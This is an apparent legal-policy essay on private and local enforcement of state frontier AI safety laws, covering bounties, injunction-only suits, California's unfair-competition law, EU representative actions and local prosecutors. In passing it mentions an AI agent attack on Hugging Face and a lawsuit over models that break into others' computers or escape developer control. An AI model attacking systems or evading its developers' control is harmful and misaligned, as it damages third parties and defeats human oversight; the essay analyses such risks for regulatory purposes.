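A fixed award could remove the incentive to wait if the state also paid for prevention. The attorney general would certify that a tip had led a developer to restore a safeguard, run a missing test or postpone a dangerous release, and the fund would pay the same amount as for a proven breach. It would be hard to decide what would have happened without the tip, because the developer will say that it always meant to run the test. The attorney general's office could check the company's internal schedule and messages, but demanding them would take a lot of work even though no case would follow.

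A legislature might therefore limit these awards to a few clear situations, such as when a company has already approved a release date with no test scheduled. This condition would exclude some deserving informants but would be hard to fake.

### Safety staff, auditors and outside testers

Reward programs usually restrict payments to people whose job is to find violations. Otherwise, a compliance officer might let a problem grow and report it to the government for money instead of telling the company to fix it. Under the chip bill, compliance and internal audit staff can collect an award only if:

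- they reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm;
- they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation; or
- they told a supervisor or a senior legal, compliance or audit official at the company at least 120 days earlier.

A state that copied this rule unchanged could make its bounty ineffective. The people who know whether a developer ran its safety tests are mostly safety staff, the same people SB 53 protects from retaliation. A developer could argue that they all work in compliance. The statute should say that testing a model or assessing its risks doesn't make someone a compliance officer.

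The exceptions would need changes too. The first should cover serious harm to people as well as financial harm. The 120-day wait is too long when a company may release a model within weeks. Fourteen days would give the developer a fair chance to correct the problem, and staff should not have to wait at all if the release is less than fourteen days away.

The independent auditors that Illinois will require are a harder case. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may not need the full reward because they already have reasons to find violations. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, which also gives the auditor a reason to overlook violations. A reasonable compromise would be to pay auditors only for reporting something the developer pressed them to leave out of the published audit.

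Outside researchers who test models before release also see a great deal. Gitau and colleagues note that many work for evaluation organisations under unpaid partnerships, so the federal bill wouldn't protect them from the developer. A state could let them claim awards, as the SEC lets outsiders do, but a developer could still cut off their access to its models, and they would need protection against that more than they would need the money.

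### When the enforcer won't act

A bounty cannot make an unwilling enforcer act. If the attorney general ignores a tip, the developer pays no penalty, and the informant receives no award and has no right to sue.

More tips to the SEC don't necessarily lead to more cases. Excluding the two prolific senders, the SEC received about a third more tips in fiscal 2025 than the year before. Over the same period, the number of enforcement actions fell by 22 percent to 456, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026), and the SEC closed 1,095 matters without taking action. Investigations can take years, so the new tips may still produce cases, but the SEC decides whether to bring them.

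Many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted that anyone would act. An employee who risked their career to inform on a frontier developer would have particular reason for doubt, because California's attorney general has not yet asked a court for a penalty under SB 53.

The chip bill offers a partial remedy by requiring the department to investigate any credible tip. A state could go further and treat a sworn tip as an enforcement petition. The attorney general would send the reasons to the informant privately if publishing them might reveal the informant's identity. The attorney general would find it much harder to defend a one-line answer about limited resources to an insider with test logs than to a watchdog relying on published documents.

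The attorney general could still refuse to act on the informant's evidence. To get around that, the legislature would have to let the informant take the evidence to court, as a relator can in a qui tam suit, or pass it to someone else who has the right to sue.

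## Private suits limited to injunctions

Under an injunction-only right, private people may sue a developer for breaking the law, but they can't win penalties or damages. A successful plaintiff gets a court order and often their lawyers' fees. An employee with test logs could pass them to someone with this right to sue.

The three frontier acts, by contrast, let the attorney general seek money but not an order to run a promised test. A private right to seek only injunctions would supply that remedy. SB 53 already has a narrow version of this right, which lets employees who suffer retaliation sue for an injunction and attorney's fees.

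### What a plaintiff must prove

Proving a breach may not be enough to win an injunction. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff in federal court must also show irreparable harm and that money could not make up for it. The judge then weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. California judges consider similar factors.

Plaintiffs should easily be able to show that money could not repair a catastrophe. In their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits quote a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Connecting such a catastrophe to a particular breach is harder. For example, a late transparency report for a modest model is unlikely to endanger anyone's life.

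Even a serious breach may not justify stopping the defendant's activity. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the U.S. Navy had dropped bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without the water-pollution permit it needed. The trial judge ordered it to apply for a permit but let the training continue, and the Supreme Court held that he had the discretion to do so. If a developer skipped a required bioweapons test, a judge might likewise order the test but leave the model available, unless there was evidence that doing so was dangerous.

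Legislators can remove judges' discretion to refuse an injunction. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam because the Endangered Species Act did not let judges weigh the dam's cost against the survival of a small fish. A frontier act could require an injunction whenever a developer has failed to publish a required document, since complying costs little. Judges should keep their discretion over suspending a model, which could cause large losses for a developer and its customers.

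A trial can take years, so the most important order may be a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial if the plaintiff is likely to win. When a California public body seeks one under a law that authorises injunctions and shows that it will probably win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The California Supreme Court adopted this presumption in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), but it doesn't apply to private plaintiffs. The attorney general would have a better chance of stopping a release than a nonprofit with the same evidence, unless the legislature extended the presumption to private plaintiffs.

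### Which orders a judge could supervise

An injunction must be specific enough for the defendant to know what would violate it. Some duties in the frontier acts fit that requirement much better than others.

| Order | How a judge could check compliance | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a missing framework or transparency report | Look at the company's website | Whether the document says enough |
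| Send the state an overdue summary of internal risks | Ask the agency | Keeping the contents confidential |
| Set up the anonymous reporting channel for staff | Sworn statements | Whether it is really anonymous |
| Run a promised assessment by a fixed date | Report from an outside tester | Whether the test was thorough |
| Suspend a model until the assessment is complete | Test public access | Use inside the company, copied weights |
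| Monitor agents continuously | Repeated inspections | No natural end date |
| Maintain "adequate" safeguards | No clear method | The judge has to set the safety standard |

The reporting channel in the third row is a duty of large developers under SB 53, as the official digest reproduced by CalMatters explains.

Even an order to publish a framework has a limited effect, because the legislatures largely let developers decide what goes in it. A judge can make a company publish something on each required subject but can't make it promise better tests. The company may also object that publication would reveal trade secrets. According to the Institute for Law & AI, xAI has made that argument against AB 2013, California's law on training data, claiming that forced disclosure takes its property without compensation. The objection would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade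 secrets.

An order to run an assessment works well if the company's framework describes the assessment. If a company has promised to test every new model for bioweapons knowledge before release, the judge can copy those words into the order, but a promise of "appropriate testing" leaves the judge very little to enforce. Developers might respond to private suits by making their frameworks vaguer, which would make New York's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail" more important.

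Suspending a model is simple when the company runs it on its own servers, because the judge can order the company to switch off customers' access. But an order can't recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

Courts would find continuous monitoring much harder to supervise. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to hear a claim that a chain of nursing homes had too few staff. To grant an injunction, the judge would have had to work out the required nursing hours at each home and keep checking them, which the court thought was a job better suited to the state's health department. A developer would surely cite that case against an order to watch its agents around the clock. Its argument would be weaker than the nursing homes' because no California agency inspects frontier developers the way the health department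 inspects nursing homes.

A judge could rely on an expert instead. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the auditors must receive unredacted information and identify any material deviations from the law, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter. Their published reports could give outsiders the evidence for a suit, and a judge could then ask the same auditor to report whether the developer had obeyed the injunction. In the other states, the judge could appoint an expert at the developer's expense.

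### Appeals and disobedience

In California, an injunction that requires the defendant to do something is automatically suspended during an appeal, while one that forbids something usually stays in force. The California Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021).

A developer could therefore delay a court-ordered test for a year or more by appealing. A plaintiff would do better to ask the judge to forbid the release until the developer had run the test. That may not work for a model already on the market, because an order to withdraw it changes the existing situation, and an appeals court might treat such an order as an order to act. A legislature could avoid the problem by ending the automatic suspension for cases under the frontier act.

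Disobeying an injunction would be cheap for a large developer. California's general contempt statute allows a fine of up to $1,000 for each act of contempt. The UCL adds a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Only public prosecutors can collect this penalty, and a company that defied a UCL order for a year would owe at most about $2.2 million under it.

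Executives have stronger reasons to obey. A judge can jail someone who is able to do what the court has ordered but refuses, and open defiance would alarm investors and customers. Still, a frontier act should set a much larger daily fine for disobedience. The fine could go to the state, so the plaintiff still wouldn't profit.

### What disability suits suggest about motives

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 offers the best evidence on how people use an injunction-only right. It requires businesses open to the public to remove barriers, such as steps without a ramp, where they can readily do so. A private plaintiff can win an injunction and lawyers' fees, but only the Justice Department can seek damages or penalties against these businesses.

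In California, plaintiffs can also recover damages, because any violation of the federal Americans with Disabilities Act violates the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which entitles a successful plaintiff to at least $4,000. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw, which defends businesses, counts the federal suits each year.

| Year | Federal disability-access suits, all states | Those in California |
|---|---|---|
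| 2021 | 11,452 | 5,930 |
| 2022 | 8,694 | 2,519 |
| 2024 | 8,800 | 3,252 |

In 2021 California had about 12 percent of the country's people and 52 percent of its suits. Seyfarth Shaw counted 1,054 suits that year in Florida, where plaintiffs have no comparable minimum award. Californians filed about three times as many per person. California's $4,000 minimum award probably explains much of the difference, though the state also had several law firms that specialised in these cases.

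The fall in filings in 2022 also suggests that damages matter. Federal judges in California were increasingly refusing to hear the state damages claim alongside the federal one, and the Ninth Circuit approved the practice in *Vo v. Choi* (2022). Plaintiffs could still have asked those judges for an injunction and fees, but filings fell by 58 percent. Many plaintiffs went to state court instead, where damages were still available. The loss of damages may not explain the whole decline, because in April 2022 the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles accused one of the busiest firms, Potter Handy, of filing fraudulent suits.

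Removing damages did not end the abuse. Deborah Laufer, a Florida woman with disabilities, sued more than 600 hotels under the federal act because their websites didn't describe their accessibility. She generally had no plan to stay at them. The Supreme Court took up one of her cases in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023) but dismissed it without deciding whether she had standing. By then a federal court in Maryland had suspended one of her lawyers for lying in fee requests and settlement talks. He had demanded $10,000 in fees per case for nearly identical complaints.

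That business depended on suing hundreds of small companies that would rather pay than fight. There are only a few large frontier developers, and all of them can afford to defend themselves, so a lawyer could not easily build a practice on quick settlements. The larger risk is a single long case. If it took 3,000 hours at $600 an hour, the fee request would be $1.8 million, which is more than SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation and might well be enough to attract a plaintiff's lawyer.

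A serious watchdog needs attorney's fees too, because an injunction brings in no money to pay its lawyers. Legislators could keep the fees and still limit abuse by banning payments to the plaintiff and requiring a judge to approve every settlement, including the fees. They could also deny fees for work done before the developer has had a short time to fix the problem.

Who pays the plaintiff's lawyers when the developer gives in early depends on the fee rule. Under the federal rule in *Buckhannon* (2001), a plaintiff generally collects fees only if a court has ordered or approved the change. A developer could run the skipped test a week after receiving the complaint, and the watchdog that sued would have to pay its own lawyers. Under California's rule, from *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), the defendant pays if the suit had merit and caused the change, and if the plaintiff made a reasonable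 attempt to settle before suing. California's rule fits frontier AI better because the law is meant to get tests run early.

### Ten residents in Massachusetts

Massachusetts offers plaintiffs much less money. Under section 7A of chapter 214 of its General Laws, any ten residents can ask a court to stop current or imminent damage to the environment. They don't have to show that the damage affects them personally, but the conduct must violate a law whose major purpose is to protect the environment.

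The residents must give 21 days' notice to the responsible agency, the attorney general and the alleged violator. A judge can waive the notice if waiting would cause irreparable damage. If the residents win, the court may award them their costs, including expert witness fees, but not damages or lawyers' fees.

Limiting private suits to injunctions leaves little for a lawyer who wants to profit from settlements. It doesn't stop people who want delay for its own sake, such as neighbours who dislike a new building and find an environmental rule that it breaks. A judge can require a bond to cover costs, but these are a small part of the harm a delay can do to a project.

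Two features would be useful in a frontier act. The first lets residents sue before the damage occurs, so an engineer who learned before a release that a test had been skipped could alert them in time to seek an emergency order. The second is payment for experts, because a case about a safety test would need several.

The lack of any award for lawyers' fees would be a serious obstacle. A few large nonprofits have their own lawyers, and some law firms work without charge, but not many could sustain a case against a frontier developer for years. The Massachusetts design would therefore suit short disputes about missing documents better than long ones about the quality of an assessment.

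### California's general statute

Californians may not need a new law to seek some of these injunctions. The UCL prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and private plaintiffs can use it to seek an injunction or restitution (the return of money or property the defendant took from them), but not damages or penalties. The UCL has no fee-shifting clause, but a separate state statute lets successful plaintiffs recover attorney's fees if they enforced an important right that benefits the public.

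Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the general public. One Beverly Hills firm, the Trevor Law Group, became notorious for suing large numbers of car repair shops and restaurants over minor violations and offering to settle for a few thousand dollars. In November 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging.

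The requirement excludes most people who merely worry about a skipped safety test. It doesn't exclude everyone with a complaint about a frontier developer.

Customers are the most obvious plaintiffs. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let buyers sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." because they had paid for locks they would not otherwise have bought. Lily Li, founder of the firm Metaverse Law, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that consumers could use companies' SB 53 disclosures as evidence of unfair and deceptive practices. But customers who say a false statement misled them must usually show that they relied on it, and few people read a frontier AI framework before buying a subscription.

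A business that an AI agent has attacked would find it easier to sue if it had lost sales or paid for repairs. Hugging Face might qualify on that basis. But such a company may prefer to settle privately, or may depend too much on the developer to sue it.

Nonprofits have a third route. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' organisation had spent 200 to 250 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy on out-of-network referrals. The California Supreme Court held that the diverted time could count as lost money or property. The work had to serve the organisation's existing mission, and time spent preparing the lawsuit didn't count.

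A group that advises schools on technology could meet this test if it had to put other work aside to warn schools about a model. A watchdog like the Midas Project might find this harder, because monitoring AI companies is its ordinary work and a developer could argue that the breach hadn't diverted it from anything.

The California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a single eligible plaintiff can seek an injunction protecting the general public without bringing a class action. It also held that a company cannot use an arbitration clause to make a customer give up that remedy altogether.

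### Can private plaintiffs enforce SB 53 through the UCL?

A UCL claim can rest on the breach of another statute. On 1 August 2013 the California Supreme Court decided two cases on whether private plaintiffs may bring such a claim when the other statute gives them no right to sue.

In *Rose v. Bank of America*, customers alleged that the bank had violated the federal Truth in Savings Act by not properly disclosing fee increases. Congress had repealed the clause that let private parties sue under the act. The court allowed the UCL claim anyway, because Congress had left state laws in place. It also reasoned that a UCL plaintiff enforces the UCL, which has its own limited remedies, rather than the statute the defendant allegedly violated.

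*Zhang v. Superior Court* concerned an insurance claim after a fire. Yanting Zhang accused her insurer of advertising that it would pay promptly when it did not intend to. The court had held in 1988 that private people could not sue under the state's Unfair Insurance Practices Act. In *Zhang* it held that they could not avoid this bar by basing a UCL claim solely on a breach of that act. But it let Zhang proceed because the insurer's alleged conduct also broke other rules, including the law against false advertising.

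The plaintiffs' argument for enforcing SB 53 this way starts with *Rose*, where Congress had taken away an existing right to sue. That seems more hostile to private suits than SB 53's silence on them. SB 53 restricts who may seek its civil penalty, but a private UCL plaintiff wouldn't ask for it. SB 53 also preserves other legal duties and remedies.

California's legislature wrote a stricter rule into the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which provides that nothing in the statute shall serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 contains no such provision.

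A developer would respond by citing *Zhang*, where the bar on private suits came from judges' reading of the insurance act rather than an express prohibition. A court could likewise infer a bar from SB 53. The legislature gave only safety employees an express right to sue, and only over retaliation. It also made incident reports confidential, and private plaintiffs would demand them. A court might conclude that the legislature wanted one public office to decide when a departure from a framework justified a lawsuit.

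The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument. In *Zhang* the court was preserving its own 1988 decision against private insurance suits, and no similar decision exists for SB 53. The employees' right to sue fits the same reading, because someone who loses a job to retaliation needs a personal remedy. Still, no appellate court appears to have ruled on the question, and a cautious nonprofit would also plead facts showing a violation of some other law. *Zhang* suggests that such a claim could survive even if the SB 53 claim failed.

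A victory on this point would help only plaintiffs who had lost money or property. If an engineer knew a company had skipped a test and found a nonprofit willing to sue, the judge might still dismiss the case because the nonprofit hadn't spent anything in response. California's legislators should write an express right to sue into SB 53 if they want private enforcement, and could copy the sentence from the privacy act if they don't.

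### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a case that may test some of these rules. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with threats from the companies' models. That claim closely follows the reasoning of the doctors' case.

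The complaint is 63 pages long and relies on the UCL's "unlawful" and "unfair" provisions, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices it calls unlawful:

- having AI systems help to build more capable successors, known as recursive self-improvement;
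- working towards AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- releasing advanced models that could contribute to a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into computers belonging to others;
- releasing models that their developers could lose control of.

The plaintiffs also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance. None of the five practices is simply a failure to follow a published framework, so a judge could decide the case without ruling on private enforcement of SB 53.

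The plaintiffs want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop each developer from building or deploying systems more capable than its best system on the day of the complaint. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

Both would be very hard to supervise. A new model may write better code than its predecessor but give worse medical advice, and the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable". Most of the research takes place inside the companies, where AI already writes much of the code. The judge would need experts to determine whether an AI system was directing the research or only helping. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks the plaintiffs will have a much harder time justifying this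 injunction. That seems right. An order against releasing a model before its promised tests were complete would be much easier to supervise.

A request for an injunction may have some effect even before a court rules on it. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that the request was still pending in mid-November, but that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would resume only once it had more safeguards. OpenAI also had other reasons to pause, including the attack on Hugging Face and several investigations.

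The nonprofits' case could also be hard to settle. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Companies already facing that accusation would be nervous about promising the nonprofits a joint slowdown.

The four nonprofits aren't asking for damages, and they appear sincere about their aims, but the order they seek could cost the developers billions of dollars. An injunction-only right discourages people who sue for money, but it doesn't limit what a plaintiff with other motives can ask for. A legislature could add a limit by allowing only orders to perform a duty in the act, or to withhold a particular model until the developer has performed that duty.

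### Why a state court may hear a case that a federal court can't

The nonprofits filed in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. A federal judge would be more likely to reject their standing.

The leading modern case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only those 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate files, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to any other business.

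The Court reasoned that Congress can create a legal right, but anyone who sues over its violation in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm similar to one that American courts have traditionally recognised. A risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction only if the harm is imminent and substantial. A member of the public would have to show that a skipped bioweapons test made an attack likely soon and likely to affect them, which almost nobody could prove. People denied information that the law requires a developer to publish would have a better claim, as in the campaign-finance cases.

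A nonprofit that had diverted its staff would probably fail too. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical groups opposed to an abortion drug argued that they had standing because they had spent money and time responding to the government's looser rules for it. The Supreme Court held that an organisation can't create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. California's highest court had accepted a similar loss under the UCL a year earlier.

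The two courts can differ because the federal rule comes from Article III of the U.S. Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that this limit doesn't bind state courts. Each state decides who may sue in its courts, and California's constitution has no equivalent clause.

A developer may try to move a state case to federal court, for example because the parties come from different states. It would then have the awkward task of persuading the federal judge that the plaintiff had suffered a real harm. If the plaintiff lacked federal standing, the judge would have to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

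State courts sometimes require plaintiffs to show an injury too, however. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a California appeals court held that a man suing over a defect in a background-check form had to show a concrete injury. New York's courts have often required environmental plaintiffs to show an injury different from the general public's. A legislature that wants people without such injuries to enforce a frontier act should say so clearly in the act.

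The act could borrow the Massachusetts wording and let any ten residents sue in state court without having to prove a loss, as the UCL requires. A rival developer could easily recruit ten residents, so the act should make them disclose who is paying for the case.

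## Suits reserved for approved organisations or local prosecutors

A legislature can limit abuse by deciding in advance who may sue. A company that wanted to hurt a rival would find it harder to enlist an established consumer organisation or a district attorney than to enlist ten residents. The European Union reserves some suits for approved organisations, and California lets city and county prosecutors enforce some of its laws alongside the attorney general.

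### How an organisation qualifies

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), known as the Representative Actions Directive, requires member states to let approved organisations sue businesses on consumers' behalf. It has applied since June 2023, but some governments have been late to write it into national law, according to the European Commission's *Representative Actions Directive* page.

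An organisation that wants to sue in other member states must meet these conditions:

- It has worked publicly to protect consumers for at least 12 months.
- Its stated purpose gives it a legitimate interest in doing so.
- It is a solvent nonprofit.
- It is independent of anyone with an economic interest in the suit, especially businesses, and has procedures to keep out their influence.
- It publishes its funding sources, structure and activities.

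A government must approve any applicant that meets all the criteria, so it can't protect a favoured company by rejecting that company's critics. For domestic suits, each country sets its own conditions and may approve an organisation for a single case. Governments must recheck approved organisations at least every five years, and a company can challenge an organisation's eligibility in court.

### Injunctions, redress and outside money

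Approved organisations can ask for an injunction, redress for consumers (such as compensation, a repair or a refund), or both.

| | Injunction | Redress |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that consumers lost something | Not needed | Needed where the underlying law requires it |
| Consumers' agreement | Not needed | They opt in or out, as national law provides |
| Outside funding | General independence rules | Detailed rules on conflicts of interest |
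| Legal costs | National rules | Loser normally pays |

The injunction is better suited to frontier AI, because a skipped safety test may not harm anyone. The organisation doesn't have to prove that the company acted deliberately or carelessly. A court can also ban a practice before it begins if the practice threatens serious or irreversible harm. Some countries make the organisation consult the company first, but the organisation can sue if the breach continues for two weeks. Two weeks would give a developer time to run a missing test, but is too long to wait if the developer is about to publish a model's weights.

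In redress cases, an organisation may not sue a competitor of its funder or a company on which the funder depends. For example, an organisation could not seek redress from OpenAI with money from Elon Musk's AI company. The organisation must show the court where the money for the case comes from, and a judge who finds a conflict of interest can make it refuse the money or end its right to bring the case.

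These detailed rules don't cover suits that seek only an injunction. A state that copied the Directive should extend them to such suits, because a rival would gain most from an order that stopped a release.

Such checks take time. The Dutch nonprofit SOMI sued X, formerly Twitter, in August 2024 over data breaches, microtargeting and hate speech. In May 2026 an Amsterdam court asked for more evidence that SOMI could afford the case and was in control of it. According to SOMI (2026), the court accepted that evidence in October, so it took 26 months to establish that the case could go ahead.

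### Does a catastrophe harm consumers?

The Directive covers only breaches of the laws on its list. The European Commission's *Article 110* page quotes the AI Act provision that adds the whole Act to that list, a change that appears to have taken effect on 2 August 2026. The public's right to complain under the AI Act doesn't cover model developers' duties, so a suit under the Directive might be the only formal way for outsiders to enforce them.

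The breach must harm, or be capable of harming, "the collective interests of consumers". The Directive defines these as consumers' general interest, and a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession. It's unclear whether a developer's failure to evaluate a model for catastrophic risks would meet this test.

An organisation could point out that EU legislators listed the whole AI Act but only four articles of an insurance directive. They explained in the preamble that the list should single out the consumer provisions of any law that also deals with other matters. By that logic, every duty in the AI Act counts as a consumer provision. The list also includes food and product-safety laws, which protect people's lives as well as their finances.

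The developer could answer from the same preamble, which states that singling out provisions isn't always feasible and limits suits to provisions that protect consumers' interests. A test for bioweapons knowledge protects everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. In its text of the 2026 amendments, the Council of the European Union describes the AI Act's aim as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and doesn't mention consumers in that passage.

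A developer might also argue, less convincingly, that only the Commission may enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The Directive's list includes the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission also enforces, and the preamble presents these suits as an addition to other enforcement mechanisms.

The organisation's case would be strongest if a developer released a public chatbot without a required evaluation, since the people at risk would include its customers. It would be weakest if the developer used the model only internally. The case would also be weak after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the direct victim was a business. An American state could avoid this dispute by letting approved organisations sue to protect the public rather than consumers.

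### The AI cases so far

European organisations have already won orders over AI products, but for harms much easier to see than a skipped test.

Offlimits, a Dutch centre that deals with online sexual abuse, sued the companies behind the chatbot Grok, which people were using to make sexual images of others without their consent. It sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir's *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026) came 30 days after the date on the summons. The order covers images of adults as well as children, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026).

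Each defendant that disobeys the order owes €100,000 a day, up to a cap that Offlimits (2026) puts at €10 million. Offlimits (2026) also argues that the order effectively applies worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the people in the images live.

In Germany, the Cologne Regional Court upheld a consumer organisation's suit over Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, and its use of minors' data for advertising, according to the consumer federation vzbv's *Urteil*. The court relied on data-protection law. Snap, which runs Snapchat, faces up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, according to Rijo (2026), *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*.

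The Grok case shows that an organisation can get an order quickly when anyone can observe the violation. For a violation inside a company, the Directive lets an organisation ask the court to make the company disclose more evidence, subject to confidentiality rules, if it has presented enough reasonably available evidence to support its claim. The organisation would still need an insider or an audit report to obtain that initial evidence.

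### Who guards the guardians?

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, give a broader reason to let outside groups sue. A regulator that deals repeatedly with the same companies can build cooperation. It overlooks technical breaches, and in return the companies fix real problems voluntarily. But familiarity also makes capture more likely, in which the regulator starts to serve the companies' interests. Rotating its staff or limiting their discretion reduces capture but also makes cooperation harder.

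Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is "tripartism", which brings a public-interest group into the relationship between the regulator and the company. The group gets all the regulator's information, a seat at its negotiations with the company and the same right to sue as the regulator.

They use a simple model to show why this could work. In their pollution example, a company that cooperates spends $2 million on compliance, while one that cheats a lenient regulator spends $1 million. Capturing the regulator is therefore worth up to $1 million. If that takes $600,000 in lobbying, the company gains $400,000. But if a group can also sue, the company must win over the group too. If that costs another $600,000, the total of $1.2 million exceeds the benefit. With *N* groups, the company pays *N* + 1 times as much for the same benefit.

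The group could be captured too, and anyone appointed to watch it would also need watching. Ayres and Braithwaite instead want the group's role to be contestable, so that other groups, or rival leaders within the group, can take it over. This requires sharing information with the group's members, who otherwise could not tell that their leaders had been captured.

Another objection is that groups may pursue narrow agendas or prefer a fight to a sensible agreement, especially if conflict attracts donations. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding groups encourages this behaviour. A group that can't see whether a company is cooperating does best by always attacking it, whereas one with information and influence can show its members results. A group would also have to persuade a judge before it could do much damage.

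They acknowledge a study of workplace safety in 34 American states, which found that labour involvement made enforcement less effective. They suggest that poor enforcement may instead have prompted workers to complain. Other workplace studies lead them to think that weak or apathetic groups are a bigger problem than zealous ones. But they describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. The article *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

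That criticism is a serious one in frontier AI, because many of the groups with the most expertise need developers' permission to test their models. For example, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Fear of losing access can influence a group even if the developer never offers a bribe. A state should therefore be wary of giving such groups the right to sue, though they could still be expert witnesses for groups that don't depend on developers.

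The Directive's open list makes enforcement more contestable than a single official watchdog would, because other organisations can qualify if an approved one becomes reluctant to sue. But approval does not give an organisation access to a regulator's files. A state could show approved organisations the confidential incident reports that developers file. It would have to impose strict secrecy, and each additional reader would increase the risk of a leak.

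### Local prosecutors and the Abbott decision

A state that distrusts private groups can increase the number of public enforcers. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general, district attorneys, county counsel and certain city attorneys can all sue on behalf of the people of California (O'Melveny, *California Supreme Court Decides Local Prosecutors Can Seek Statewide Recovery*, 2020). Unlike private plaintiffs, they can seek penalties and don't have to show that they lost money or property.

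Local prosecutors have already used their power to sue over AI. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of websites that made fake nude images of people without their consent.

In California, a local prosecutor's suit under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) can cover the whole state. Orange County's district attorney sued Abbott Laboratories and other drug companies, alleging they had conspired to delay a cheaper version of a cholesterol drug. Abbott argued that he could not seek money for violations outside his county. A divided appeals court agreed in 2018, but the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed in June 2020. The UCL Practitioner's *UCL's extraterritorial reach in public prosecutor actions* (2020) quotes the court's conclusion that the UCL gives district attorneys "broad civil enforcement authority".

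The decision greatly increases the penalties a local prosecutor can seek. If all 100,000 misled customers in the earlier example were Californians and 8,000 of them lived in Orange County, the county's district attorney could seek the full $250 million, rather than the $20 million available in a suit limited to the county.

Under SB 53, by contrast, only the attorney general can seek penalties. A California district attorney can bring a civil case only if a statute grants that power, according to a precedent listed in Midpage's *Abbott Laboratories v. Super. Ct* (2020). A district attorney who learned that a developer had skipped a promised test could try a UCL claim based on the breach, but would face the same objection as a private plaintiff, that the legislature wanted the attorney general alone to decide whether to enforce the law.

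### Several enforcers, one developer

If local prosecutors could sue, a developer would find it harder to escape enforcement just because one official was reluctant to act. California has 58 district attorneys, each answering to different voters, so a developer that had won over the attorney general could still be sued by prosecutors in San Francisco or Los Angeles. However, most county offices have no AI specialists, so only a few could bring a serious case.

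Even a few authorised plaintiffs could make incompatible demands. One might insist that a developer publish its full test results, while another might want the details kept from potential attackers. Horvitz & Levy's *Abbott Laboratories v Superior Court* (2020) warns that the ruling could make the law on unfair business practices less consistent. The firm had filed a brief in the case. Appeals courts can eventually settle such disagreements, but until then a developer might have to satisfy several readings of its framework.

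Settlements are a harder problem. A district attorney can't give up the attorney general's powers in a settlement, according to another precedent on Midpage's list, so a developer that settles with one county may still face the state. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court*, Justice Liu quotes the trial judge, who expected this and predicted "more players in any kind of settlement".

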